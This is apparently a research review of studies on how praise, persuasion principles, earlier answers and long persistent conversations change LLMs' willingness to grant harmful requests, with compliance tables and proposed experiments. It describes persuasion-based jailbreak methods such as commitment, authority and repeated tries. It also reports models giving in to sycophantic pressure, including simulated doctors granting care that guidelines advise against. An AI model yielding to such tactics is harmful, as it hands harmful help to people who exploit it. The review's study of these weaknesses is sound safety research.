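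The Alpaca examples could also have weakened refusal especially under pressure, because a model trained to follow instructions may follow the demand in each suffix. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same mixture and none on Alpaca alone.

The injected models recovered even though they trained on the same Alpaca examples, which suggests that those examples don't explain the whole loss. But the researchers added the direction during the Alpaca examples as well as the sycophantic ones, so a strong injection could have changed what the models learned from both. Training another copy on 2,000 Alpaca examples alone would show how much of the loss comes from learning to follow instructions.

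Even if the sycophantic answers caused most of the loss, the effect may not be the same size in commercial assistants. Half of the training examples were deliberately sycophantic, and the experiment didn't test whether adding refusal training would protect the models under pressure.

The results also can't isolate the effect of flattery, because the published refusal rates combine all four suffixes. If the suffixes were spread evenly, about 74 requests had the praise suffix, and the margin of error for an interaction effect would be about twice as large for that group as for the full set. Even with separate figures for praise, researchers would need to test the compliment and the demand separately to tell their effects apart.

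Each request was also a single message with no earlier conversation. Unlike the tenant's thanks for the two letters, the praise came after the harmful request and didn't refer to anything the model had done. It may have looked more like manipulation than gratitude, which could make it more or less effective than praise in an ordinary conversation.

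## What praise alone does to compliance

In Wang and colleagues' test, every compliment came with a demand for a direct answer. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) left out the demand and compared praise with six other forms of persuasion. Praise raised compliance with harmful requests from 19% to 26%, one of the smallest effects they found. Wording changes unrelated to praise often made a bigger difference.

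### Seven forms of persuasion

The seven forms come from *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are smaller models in their families. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Every request was for help making a regulated substance. The researchers took candidates from US government lists of controlled drugs and precursor chemicals, sorted them by pharmacological type and tested them all in a pilot. They then picked one substance from each of six types, excluding any that the models always refused or always helped with.

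For each of seven forms of persuasion, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They tested both versions with three models and six substances, running 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations, or 126,000 in all.

Another language model graded the answers as no, partial or full compliance. Partial answers named some ingredients but left out details, such as quantities, that full answers included. Two people also graded a sample, and their ratings correlated with the model's at about 0.73. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, puts the sample at 70 conversations and says the published rates cover models that complied "in some capacity". The rates therefore seem to include partial answers, some of which may not have been usable.

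Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The last column of the table is calculated from the rounded rates.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | With persuasion | Odds of complying multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | Appreciation of the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |
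| Scarcity | A time limit | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Authority | A request from a famous expert | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Social proof | A claim that others often ask the same | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |
| Commitment | A milder request, already granted | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |

The control rates range from 19% to 57%, which makes the principles hard to rank. Scarcity has a larger effect than liking in percentage points, but the two effects are equal when measured in odds. The results also depend on how the researchers expressed each principle, and a different compliment might have had a larger or smaller effect. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking.

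### Appreciation and a claimed history

In the liking condition, the user tells the model how much they appreciate its clear explanations of this kind of procedure. The compliment also implies that the model has given such explanations before. If the control had included nothing about the past, a rise in compliance could have come from either the praise or that implication.

In the control, the user therefore also mentions the past, saying they are getting in touch because the model has discussed such procedures before. Both prompts claim a shared history but only one expresses appreciation, so appreciation should account for most of the 7-point difference.

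The match isn't perfect, because a model that has discussed a procedure may have refused to give it, whereas a model that explains procedures clearly must have given some. Part of the 7 points could come from this stronger hint that the model has helped before, which would be closer to a commitment effect than to flattery.

Both liking prompts, including the control, also gave the model a role to play and mentioned its past explanations. In the published examples, only the control for commitment simply asks the question, and the models complied with those controls 47% of the time. If the wording was the same for all six substances, the models helped much less often when the user praised them (26%) than when the user just asked. Something in the framing of the liking prompts apparently made the models more cautious, and praise only partly offset that effect.

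The effect of praise depends on what the flattering message is compared with. Adding appreciation to an otherwise similar message made the models somewhat more compliant, but replacing a plain question with this particular flattering message would have made them less compliant.

With 9,000 conversations in each group, the margin of error for the 7-point rise is about 1 point. But this margin covers only chance variation in how these models answer these prompts. The researchers repeated each prompt 500 times, and repetition can't show how much the result would change with another compliment or kind of request.

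Results for individual models could also differ a good deal from the average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that, for one substance, the family tie raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, compared with a rise from 23% to 45% across all models and substances. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, so praise raised it in each of the three models. The rise was statistically significant in 19 of the 21, but the researchers' summary doesn't identify the two exceptions, and both could be in the liking condition.

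The size of the rise also depends on the choice of substances, because the researchers chose requests that the models sometimes granted and sometimes refused. If a model granted only 1% of requests for forged doctor's notes and praise again multiplied the odds by 1.5, it would grant about 1.5% after praise. Nobody has shown that the multiplier stays the same for requests that models almost always refuse, but a 7-point rise is unlikely for those requests.

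### The earlier study of GPT-4o mini

A year earlier, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues had run a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), on GPT-4o mini, a small model without a reasoning step. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Each of the seven principles again had a persuasive prompt and a control, and they ran 1,000 conversations for each version of each request, or 28,000 in all.

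Praise raised compliance with the insult request from 28.3% to 49.6%, apparently a much stronger effect than in the later study. But the insult was harmless, and the user had asked for it and said it was fine. The result therefore shows that praise can reduce a model's reluctance, not that it makes the model comply with harmful requests.

On the drug request, praise had no detectable effect. The table adds the plain request, which again served as the control for commitment.

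| Prompt | Insult | Regulated drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 18.8% | 0.7% |
| Praise for humans, then the request | 28.3% | 99.9% |
| Praise for the model, then the request | 49.6% | 99.6% |

The second row is the liking control. It compliments humanity, so that both prompts are equally positive and differ only in whom they praise. It also presents the request as a favour and, for the drug request, mentions the subject it belongs to. These additions raised compliance with the drug request from almost never to almost always, though none of them flattered the model, and this left no room for praise to raise it further.

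The matched controls show that a model's refusals can easily change for reasons that have little to do with praise. The flattering prompt got an answer 99.6% of the time and the plain request 0.7%, but comparing only those two prompts would wrongly attribute the whole 99-point difference to praise. In the later study, the same kind of comparison would wrongly suggest that praise makes models safer.

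The effects of the other principles also depended on the request. When the researchers tried three more insults and two more drugs, the average rise in compliance across all seven principles fell from 38.7 to 28.4 points. Commitment remained the most reliable, but the order of the others changed between requests.

A pilot also tested the larger GPT-4o with seven requests and seven persuasion principles. In 12 of the 49 combinations, the model complied every time even without persuasion, and in 10 it never complied, with or without persuasion. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

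Praise raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with requests for insults by about 21 points, compared with 7 points for compliance in the later study. This doesn't show that newer models resist flattery better, because the studies also differed in their requests, compliments and grading. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller overall effect in the later study partly to its harder requests.

### When a model notices the flattery

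The models sometimes detected the persuasion tactic. In the liking condition, one model's reasoning included the line "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a tactic they "rebel against it" and compliance rates "plummet", so the researchers had to make some prompts subtler.

This shows that at least one model could identify flattery as a tactic without being told to look for it, but not that noticing it made the model refuse. A model might be more likely to comment on the user's motives when it is already inclined to refuse, and what it writes in its reasoning may not determine its answer. The researchers also don't report how often the models noticed the flattery, or how often those that noticed it still complied.

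If noticing the praise does matter, the average could combine two opposite effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model notices the praise in 20% of conversations and complies in 5% of those, but complies in 31% of the rest. Overall it would comply about 26% of the time, as the models in the study did. Compared with the control rate of 19%, praise would have lowered compliance by 14 percentage points when the model noticed it and raised compliance by 12 points when the model didn't.

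That would be worrying for ordinary thanks, which give a model little reason for suspicion. The tenant's praise for two real letters is plausible, whereas a stranger who opens with lavish compliments and then asks for a forged doctor's note looks manipulative. A study could test this by varying how obvious the flattery is while keeping the request the same.

Meincke and colleagues conclude from the remaining effect that susceptibility to persuasion lies below the level of explicit reasoning. The evidence for this is thin, because they enabled reasoning in every conversation of the main study. They would need to run the same models without reasoning to learn whether reasoning weakens, strengthens or doesn't change the effect of praise.

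### Politeness and tone

Politeness is a weaker social cue than praise, since saying "please" expresses no opinion of the model, but it made a large difference to some older models. Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, asked four OpenAI models to write social media posts for an invented character who likes to spread disinformation. The requests were polite, neutral or impolite, and the topics included vaccines and climate change. Two of the researchers checked all 19,800 posts for false or misleading content.

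The two newer models also received a standing instruction describing them as either "an AI assistant" or "a helpful assistant". The table shows how often each model produced disinformation.

| Model | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci-002 | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "AI assistant" | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "helpful assistant" | 96% | 96% | 94% |
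| GPT-4, "AI assistant" | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "helpful assistant" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between polite and neutral requests measures the effect of courtesy better than the gap between polite and impolite ones, because the impolite prompt also told the model that the user had no time to waste. Even the polite-neutral gap may overstate the effect, because the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a polite version that a model would probably grant and an impolite one that it probably wouldn't.

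The word "helpful" in the prompt increased compliance more than the word "please" did. It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance with neutral requests from 77% to 96%, and politeness then added nothing. Because this was a prompt instruction rather than training, it is weak evidence about the interaction effect. The push towards helpfulness raised compliance for every tone instead of making the model more responsive to a pleasant one, but with compliance near 100%, a larger response to politeness would have been impossible to see.

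The user's tone seems to matter much less for questions with a correct answer. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) put 570 questions to GPT-4o ten times in each of several tones. The model averaged 88.6% when the prompts used a tone labelled "sycophantic" and 88.7% when they used a polite one. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared tones from very polite to very rude on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and found small differences that were mostly not statistically significant.

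These null results may not apply to refusal. A model knows the same chemistry or law however nicely someone asks, but what it infers about the person may affect whether it decides to help. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* leaves compliance with safety rules for future work.

### Other kinds of pressure

Praise might affect compliance less through its content than as another way of pressing for an answer. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test in simulated emergency medicine, seems to support this idea, though none of its tactics was praise. A language model played a patient who wanted one of three things that medical guidelines advise against: a scan for a simple headache, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or strong painkillers for a recent back strain. Nineteen models each played the doctor, with instructions to be empathetic and follow the guidelines.

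In each of 1,425 encounters, the patient kept asking for ten exchanges and used one of five tactics:

- expressing fear
- citing the experience of friends or other doctors
- challenging the doctor's judgement
- treating the treatment as already decided
- citing supposed research

The doctors gave in 35.1% to 39.3% of the time, depending on the tactic, and no two tactics differed significantly. Peng and colleagues interpreted this as a general susceptibility to pressure. But the study had no patient who asked without using a tactic, so it can't show how much any of the five added. The similar rates might mean that all five worked equally well, or that none mattered and the doctors gave in because the patient asked ten times. With 285 encounters for each tactic, the comparison could also easily have missed a difference as small as the 7 points that Meincke and colleagues found for praise.

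Compliance depended far more on the model than on the tactic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 mini never complied, and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. Differences between models accounted for about 64% of the variation left after allowing for tactic and scenario. Compliance also depended on the request. GPT-5 never agreed to the antibiotics or the painkillers but ordered the scan in 52% of encounters.

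Models can respond to the same tactic in opposite ways. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested a technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. People are more likely to grant the smaller request after refusing the larger one. Jordan compared this technique with asking for the smaller thing directly, using nine models from three providers.

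Anthropic's Opus 5 granted the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, and 29.3% when asked directly. Making the larger request first reduced compliance by 15.5 to 23.0 percentage points in the frontier models of OpenAI and Google and in Claude Haiku 4.5. In all nine models, a refused request on an unrelated topic had less effect than a related one, so the models were responding to the move from a larger request to a smaller one and not only to having just refused something.

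Meincke and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 and found that all seven persuasion principles raised its compliance. If the model had a general, human-like weakness for persuasion, praise should have raised its compliance in Jordan's test too, but it did not. The small positive effect of praise in three models is therefore a poor predictor of its effect in a fourth.

### Human text or human feedback

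In a 2025 preprint, Meincke and colleagues suggest two reasons why persuasion works on models. One is that models learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and help those who are nice to them. They propose that compliments often come just before requests in such text, and that a model could learn that cooperation usually follows. They did not measure how often this happens.

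Their second reason is that human raters reward answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative. Training on these ratings could teach a model to respond to social pressure as an obliging person would. Of their explanations, this one would link praise to helpfulness training. Wang and colleagues point out that a plain harmful request leaves the user's expectations largely unstated, whereas adding praise, trust or disappointment makes pleasing the user part of the request. A model trained to earn approval would be more likely to comply in the second case.

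Both explanations predict that praise will make a finished assistant somewhat more compliant, and that this will happen in models from different companies. All of these companies train on human text and then on some measure of what people want. The results from Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash therefore can't support one explanation over the other.

One observation fits the first explanation a little better. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something when told that a survey of people favoured it, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following other people, but few of people following polls of machines. However, raters might have taught the same distinction, and the example concerns social proof rather than praise.

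The first explanation is also too flexible, because it fits opposite results. Human writing includes many flatterers who want something and many people who recognize their motives, so a model could learn from it either to cooperate after a compliment or to become suspicious. In Wang and colleagues' two larger models, pressure weakened refusal only after training on sycophantic answers. This is some evidence for the second explanation, although the pressure always included a demand and so was never praise alone.

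Jordan's results and those of Peng and colleagues also suggest that later training matters. Models from large developers respond to persuasion very differently, sometimes in opposite directions, even though the developers probably start from broadly similar collections of human text. But the developers also differ in how they train their models to refuse, which could produce these differences even if none of them had rewarded pleasing the user.

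To test this directly, researchers could run the liking prompt and its matched control on the published checkpoints of an open model such as OLMo 3. If the gap between the two prompts already existed after pre-training, human text would be enough to explain it. If the gap appeared or grew during SFT or preference optimisation, later training would have to be part of the explanation.

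## What happens when a request builds on the model's earlier answers

Meincke and colleagues tested seven forms of persuasion and found that praise was among the weakest and commitment was the strongest. When the conversation already contained an answer to a milder request, compliance with the harmful one rose from 47% to 83%. In Jordan's study, however, answering one harmless question first made all nine models less likely to grant the next request. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that an earlier answer raises compliance only when the next request asks for the same kind of thing.

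### A milder request first

In the commitment condition, the user first asks how to make a milder substance related to the regulated one, and the assistant explains it in full. The user then asks about the regulated substance. In the control condition, the user asks only that last question.

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, which Freedman and Fraser tested on people in 1966. According to *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), people who had done a small favour were more likely, three days later, to let researchers visit their homes than people who had only agreed to the favour, only become familiar with the researchers, or heard only the large request. To explain the effect, Freedman and Fraser suggested that people may feel obliged to carry on, may have become more interested in the subject, or may no longer be able to refuse by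 saying that they never do this kind of thing.

Meincke and colleagues' control corresponds only to the people who heard just the large request, so it can't show whether the difference came from the assistant's earlier compliance, the chemistry already discussed, or simply having had an earlier exchange.

Making the milder request first multiplied the odds of complying by 5.5, while praise multiplied them by 1.5. This comparison favours commitment, because the researchers tested praise against a closely matched message but commitment against a bare question. The earlier answer may also have made the later one easier to write, since partial answers counted as compliance and a model could have reused ingredients from its explanation of the milder substance.

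Jordan describes the first answer as scripted, meaning the researchers supplied it. This avoided a selection bias, because keeping only conversations in which the model itself answered the milder request would have selected the cases where it was most likely to help. But it also means the models were continuing from answers they might not have given.

The effect varied between models. Compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8% in GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% in Gemini 3 Flash, according to Jordan. In Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose by only 15.9 points, so commitment came fifth of the seven principles for that model. But the pooled rates imply that Haiku 4.5 already complied with about 82% of the plain requests, so its rate could have risen by only about 18 points. Its odds of complying rose at least sixfold, compared with fourfold for GPT-5 mini.

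Researchers also report high success rates for attacks that escalate gradually from harmless to harmful requests, with averages of 84% to 94% in two studies that Jordan cites.

### Four conversations with the same ending

Jordan asked nine models 60 questions, each calling for one negative verdict about a class of real organisations. One question, for example, was which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. Each conversation ended with the same question, word for word, and only the earlier exchange changed:

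- **Direct:** the question is the whole conversation.
- **Harmless answer:** the user first asks a neutral factual question on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer, and the model answers it.
- **Larger request:** the user first asks the model to rank every organisation of that kind, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagrees. The model usually refuses.
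- **Unrelated refusal:** the model first refuses a larger request taken from one of the other questions.

Every model had each conversation ten times per question. Two judge models from other developers read each final answer, and it counted as compliance only if both agreed. The effect of an earlier exchange is:

effect = average over the 60 questions of (share complied after the exchange − share complied when asked directly)

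If a model answers a question in two of ten direct conversations and in seven of ten after refusing the larger request, that question contributes a difference of 50 percentage points. Each question is compared only with itself, so a few easy or difficult questions can't create an effect.

The table shows how often each model gave the verdict. The unrelated refusals come from a separate run. In that run, the rates for direct questions and larger requests were within about 2 points of those in the table.

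| Model | Direct | After a harmless answer | After an unrelated refusal | After the larger request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
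| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

A harmless answer lowered compliance in every model, by 17.8 points on average. The drops in Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5 were not statistically significant, but those models already rarely gave a verdict.

The larger request raised compliance in Opus 5 and three other Anthropic models, lowered it in three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no clear difference in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, so different starting points don't explain their opposite reactions. None of the 5,400 replies after a larger request mentioned a tactic, so the drops in compliance don't seem to come from models detecting one, although a reply may not mention everything that affected it.

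Some of the rise in Opus 5 looks like a commitment effect. Opus 5 plainly refused the larger request in only 57.5% of conversations, and in the others it often gave part or all of the ranking. After a plain refusal, it gave the single verdict 42.3% of the time, compared with 97% to 98% otherwise. These groups aren't directly comparable, because the model probably answered the larger request more often on easier questions. When Jordan kept only the conversations with a plain refusal, the rise was still 33.7 points, or 27.0 points with each conversation, rather than each question, weighted equally.

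### Requests for opinions and requests for usable help

A verdict on advertising agencies is very different from instructions for making a drug. Two AI coders read the refusals of the verdict questions and agreed in 53 of 60 cases that the model had declined because it would be guessing. They did not agree in any case that it had declined because the request was wrong. Jordan chose the questions because Opus 5 had refused each one at least once in four trial runs, and says the results don't support any claim about persuasion in general.

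A second experiment used requests from public refusal tests that the models had sometimes refused and sometimes granted. It excluded the most clearly harmful requests, but most of the rest asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. A harmless earlier answer made little difference to compliance. Asking for a larger version first did not significantly raise compliance in any of the six models tested. In Opus 5, compliance fell by an estimated 13.3 points, but this came from 30 requests with one conversation in each condition, and the margin of error was about 20 points.

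The kind of output requested mattered far more. Jordan rewrote 265 of the requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. The tenant's assistant might explain what a doctor's note usually contains but still refuse to forge one. The second experiment suggests that giving the explanation first would not make the assistant much more likely to forge the note, though none of the requests in that experiment came from the clearly harmful group.

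### Whether the earlier answer was of the same kind

Three models appear in both studies, so differences between the models can't easily explain the contrast. The Haiku 4.5 figures for harmful requests are estimates from the pooled rates.

| Model | Harmful request, direct | After answering a milder one | Verdict question, direct | After a factual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | about 82% | about 98% | 29.8% | 0.3% |
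| GPT-5 mini | 32.7% | 65.8% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.2% | 86.1% | 14.2% | 3.7% |

In the study by Meincke and colleagues, the earlier answer was a procedure for making a substance, and the later request was for another. In Jordan's study, the earlier answer was common knowledge, and the later request was for a damaging opinion with little evidence behind it. A careful factual answer may have set a standard that a guess could not meet. This would also explain why the fall did not appear with requests from the public tests, since an AI coder judged that all 20 refusals it examined from those tests were about the request being wrong, not about uncertainty.

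Opus 5's behaviour also fits this account. After giving part or all of a ranking, it nearly always gave the single verdict, which was the same kind of judgement on a smaller scale.

Neither study tried both kinds of earlier answer with the same final request. The study of harmful requests didn't test a conversation that starts with an ordinary chemistry question, and the study of verdict questions didn't test one in which the model first gives a milder opinion, such as which agency makes the dullest advertisements. If compliance depends on how similar the earlier answer is to the final request, the chemistry question should have little effect and the milder opinion should raise compliance.

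On this account, the tenant's two letters about the heating should do little to make the assistant more likely to forge a doctor's note, because they were honest and written in the tenant's own name. The note would be a much smaller step if the assistant had already written a reference and signed it with a neighbour's name.

### Four explanations for the commitment effect

Even if similarity matters, it could do so for several reasons. For each one, the table gives a prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

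| Explanation | Why an earlier answer would raise compliance | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency with its own text | The model keeps to what it has already said or done | The effect shrinks if the same answer carries another assistant's name |
| Imitation of a pattern | The model continues whatever pattern the conversation contains | The name makes no difference, and earlier refusals make refusal more likely |
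| A legitimate-looking topic | The earlier exchange suggests an innocent purpose | The same material works if the user supplies it and the assistant has granted nothing |
| A wish to please | The model tries to keep a satisfied user satisfied | Thanks increase the effect, and so does training that rewards approval |

The clearest evidence for consistency comes from questions about geography. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The models then saw advice attributed to another model, or no advice, and gave a final answer. In some runs the first answer stayed visible, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When told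 that the visible answer came from another model, Gemma no longer stuck to it.

If the models were only imitating an earlier answer, it would not matter whose answer it was, so this result favours consistency as the explanation. But keeping an answer to the same question is a smaller step than granting a new and more harmful request. The same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so their tendency to keep an earlier answer did not make them hard to sway in general.

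*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o would be consistent across two tasks. The researchers had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him based on its broad knowledge. The ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. They moved further when the researchers had told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them.

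People show a similar sensitivity to choice, and Lehr and colleagues conclude that part of the shift resembles a human drive for consistency. But about three-quarters of the shift remained when they ordered GPT-4o to write the essay instead of offering a choice. They call this remainder a possible "context window effect", in which positive text makes further positive text more likely, much like imitation. The extra shift that came with a choice persisted after they controlled for essay quality, as rated by another model, so better essays did not explain it. However, the offer of a choice also included information about what would be useful to the user, so a tendency to please the user could have contributed.

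Earlier agreement can also change what a model says without changing what it does. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a study of collusion, an AI trading agent inherited a conversation history containing Deutsche Bank's real replies. The history more than doubled how often the agent agreed in words with requests from another bank, UBS, but had no detectable effect on its trades. Each version of the experiment had only ten runs, so the study could have missed a modest effect on trades. Still, the result is a reason not to treat studies of attitudes or agreement as evidence about harmful compliance.

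In Jordan's main experiment, an unrelated refusal made five of the nine models more likely to refuse the next request, as expected if models simply imitate the pattern in the conversation. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 showed no clear change, and Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more compliant, so imitation can't be the whole explanation for every model.

Jordan suggests that a model stays consistent with the policy expressed in its last answer. After refusing to present a ranking as objective fact, it can still give a single opinion without contradicting itself. Its reason for refusing to write harmful instructions also applies to a shorter set, so asking for less does not make it more likely to comply. This explanation fits the difference between the two experiments, but it is inferred from the models' behaviour and does not explain why an unrelated refusal should affect different models in opposite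 ways.

The idea that an earlier exchange makes the topic look legitimate has less support. Harmless questions on the same topic did not raise compliance in Jordan's experiments, as they should have if showing an ordinary interest in the subject were enough. In the reciprocity prompts of Meincke and colleagues, the user offers the model instructions for a milder substance, which in the published examples is the same one the assistant explains in the commitment condition. Models complied 24% of the time when the user had photographed the instructions and 31% when the user had copied them out by hand, compared with 47% for a plain question and 83% after the assistant had explained the milder substance itself.

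The milder material therefore seems to have mattered much more when it came from the assistant. This comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts differed in other ways and instructions supplied by the user may have looked suspicious. It also can't distinguish consistency from imitation, since both predict that the assistant's answer will have more influence than a document from the user.

The evidence on whether models give way in order to please users is indirect and mostly negative. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested whether eight models would adopt an answer that a user kept pushing. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time and emotional messages 13.2%, although emotional messages should have worked better if models gave way in order to please. Of the answers that models had adopted by the end, 84.0% first appeared after the first push.

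These models gave way on answers rather than granting harmful requests, and an emotional appeal is different from thanks. Emotion did matter in at least one case. Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of users' personal choices dropped from 85% to 30% when the user's mood turned from joy to despair, compared with 72% at the same point when the user had been in despair throughout. The model's response depended on how the user's mood had changed, which a single-message test would miss.

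Consistency and imitation are the better-supported explanations, and both could come from learning to predict text. If so, a strong commitment effect would be weak evidence that training for approval had made a model easier to exploit.

### Adding praise for a real answer

No published experiment appears to test praise for an answer the model actually gave earlier in the conversation. Wang and colleagues used single messages, and the user in Meincke and colleagues' liking condition praised explanations that were not in the conversation.

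A test with two factors could measure both effects at once. In every conversation, the assistant would first answer either an unrelated harmless request or a milder version of the harmful one, so that the user always has an answer to praise. The user would then praise the answer or make a neutral remark of similar length, and finally make the harmful request in the same words each time. The compliance rates below are invented.

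| Earlier answer | After a neutral remark | After praise for the answer | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated and harmless | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| Milder version of the request | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

In this example, the milder request alone adds 20 points and praise alone adds 3, but together they add 35. The remaining 12 points are the extra effect of praising an answer that the next request builds on. Praise also multiplies the odds by more in the second row (1.9) than in the first (1.3), so the conclusion is the same whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. Similar increases in both rows would suggest that praise has a similar effect whatever the assistant has just done.

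The researchers should supply the same earlier answers in all conversations. They should also test the harmful request on its own, because Jordan's results show that even a harmless exchange can change compliance. Repeating some conversations with the earlier answer attributed to another assistant would help show whether the model is staying consistent with its own answers or imitating any answer it sees.

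The number of different requests matters more than the number of repetitions of each one. In Opus 5, the effect of asking for the larger version first had a standard deviation of about 31 points across questions. If the additional effect of praise varied as much, 60 requests would give a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, small enough to detect the 12 points in the example. Six requests would give a margin of at least 25 points, however many times the researchers repeated each one.

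Running the test on two copies of one model, with only one trained to please the user, would show whether that training is responsible. If it is, praise should raise compliance more in the trained copy, especially when the request builds on the praised answer.

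## Whether longer conversations weaken refusal by themselves

Most of the experiments so far used conversations of one or two exchanges, but people often talk to an assistant for much longer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer.

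A long conversation could weaken refusal because the user gets more tries, because the model's earlier answers make further ones more likely, or because the model drifts from its usual character. Length alone might also weaken refusal, so a user who flatters a model for an hour could get a harmful answer even if the praise made no difference.

### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, an automatic classifier, labelled each of the assistant's replies safe or unsafe.

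The researchers measured conversation length by depth, the number of messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. For the shorter conversations, they generated two versions of every message, which gave 2,048 different conversations by depth 11, and repeated this ten times. For the longer ones, they ran 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

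| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety began to fall around depth 3 or 4, about the assistant's second reply, and then declined more slowly. Short safety tests would miss much of this decline. For example, the multi-turn tests in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent open-weight model, average three turns.

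The decline is large and occurs in all six combinations, but two requests are too few to show how common it is, however many conversations the researchers ran. The results also depend on one classifier, whose labels the researchers did not compare with human judgements. A reply can be safe without being a refusal, or unsafe without containing usable help, especially in medical advice.

All three models are small or mid-sized, so larger assistants may refuse more consistently. The simulated user was persistent rather than flattering, and the study did not include versions of the models without helpfulness training. It therefore tests whether models keep refusing repeated requests, not whether helpfulness training makes them vulnerable to praise.

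### Repeated tries

Suppose the tenant keeps asking for the forged doctor's note, and each time the assistant has a 5% chance of writing it, regardless of what came before. After 11 requests, the chance that it has written the note at least once is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%.

| Number of requests | Chance that this reply complies | Chance that at least one reply has complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
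| 6 | 5% | 26% |
| 11 | 5% | 43% |
| 25 | 5% | 72% |
| 51 | 5% | 93% |

A study that reports whether a model ever complied would find longer conversations much more dangerous, even though the model's resistance never changed. The danger is real because the tenant may need only one forged note, but it comes from the number of tries. Opening 11 new conversations would work just as well for the tenant.

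*AutoAdv* (2025), a study of automated attacks, reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% with five, and suggests that long interactions erode a model's defences. But if each turn were an independent try with a 35% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 88% of the time, so repetition alone could account for the increase. In practice it probably accounts for less, because a model that refuses a request once is more likely than average to refuse it again.

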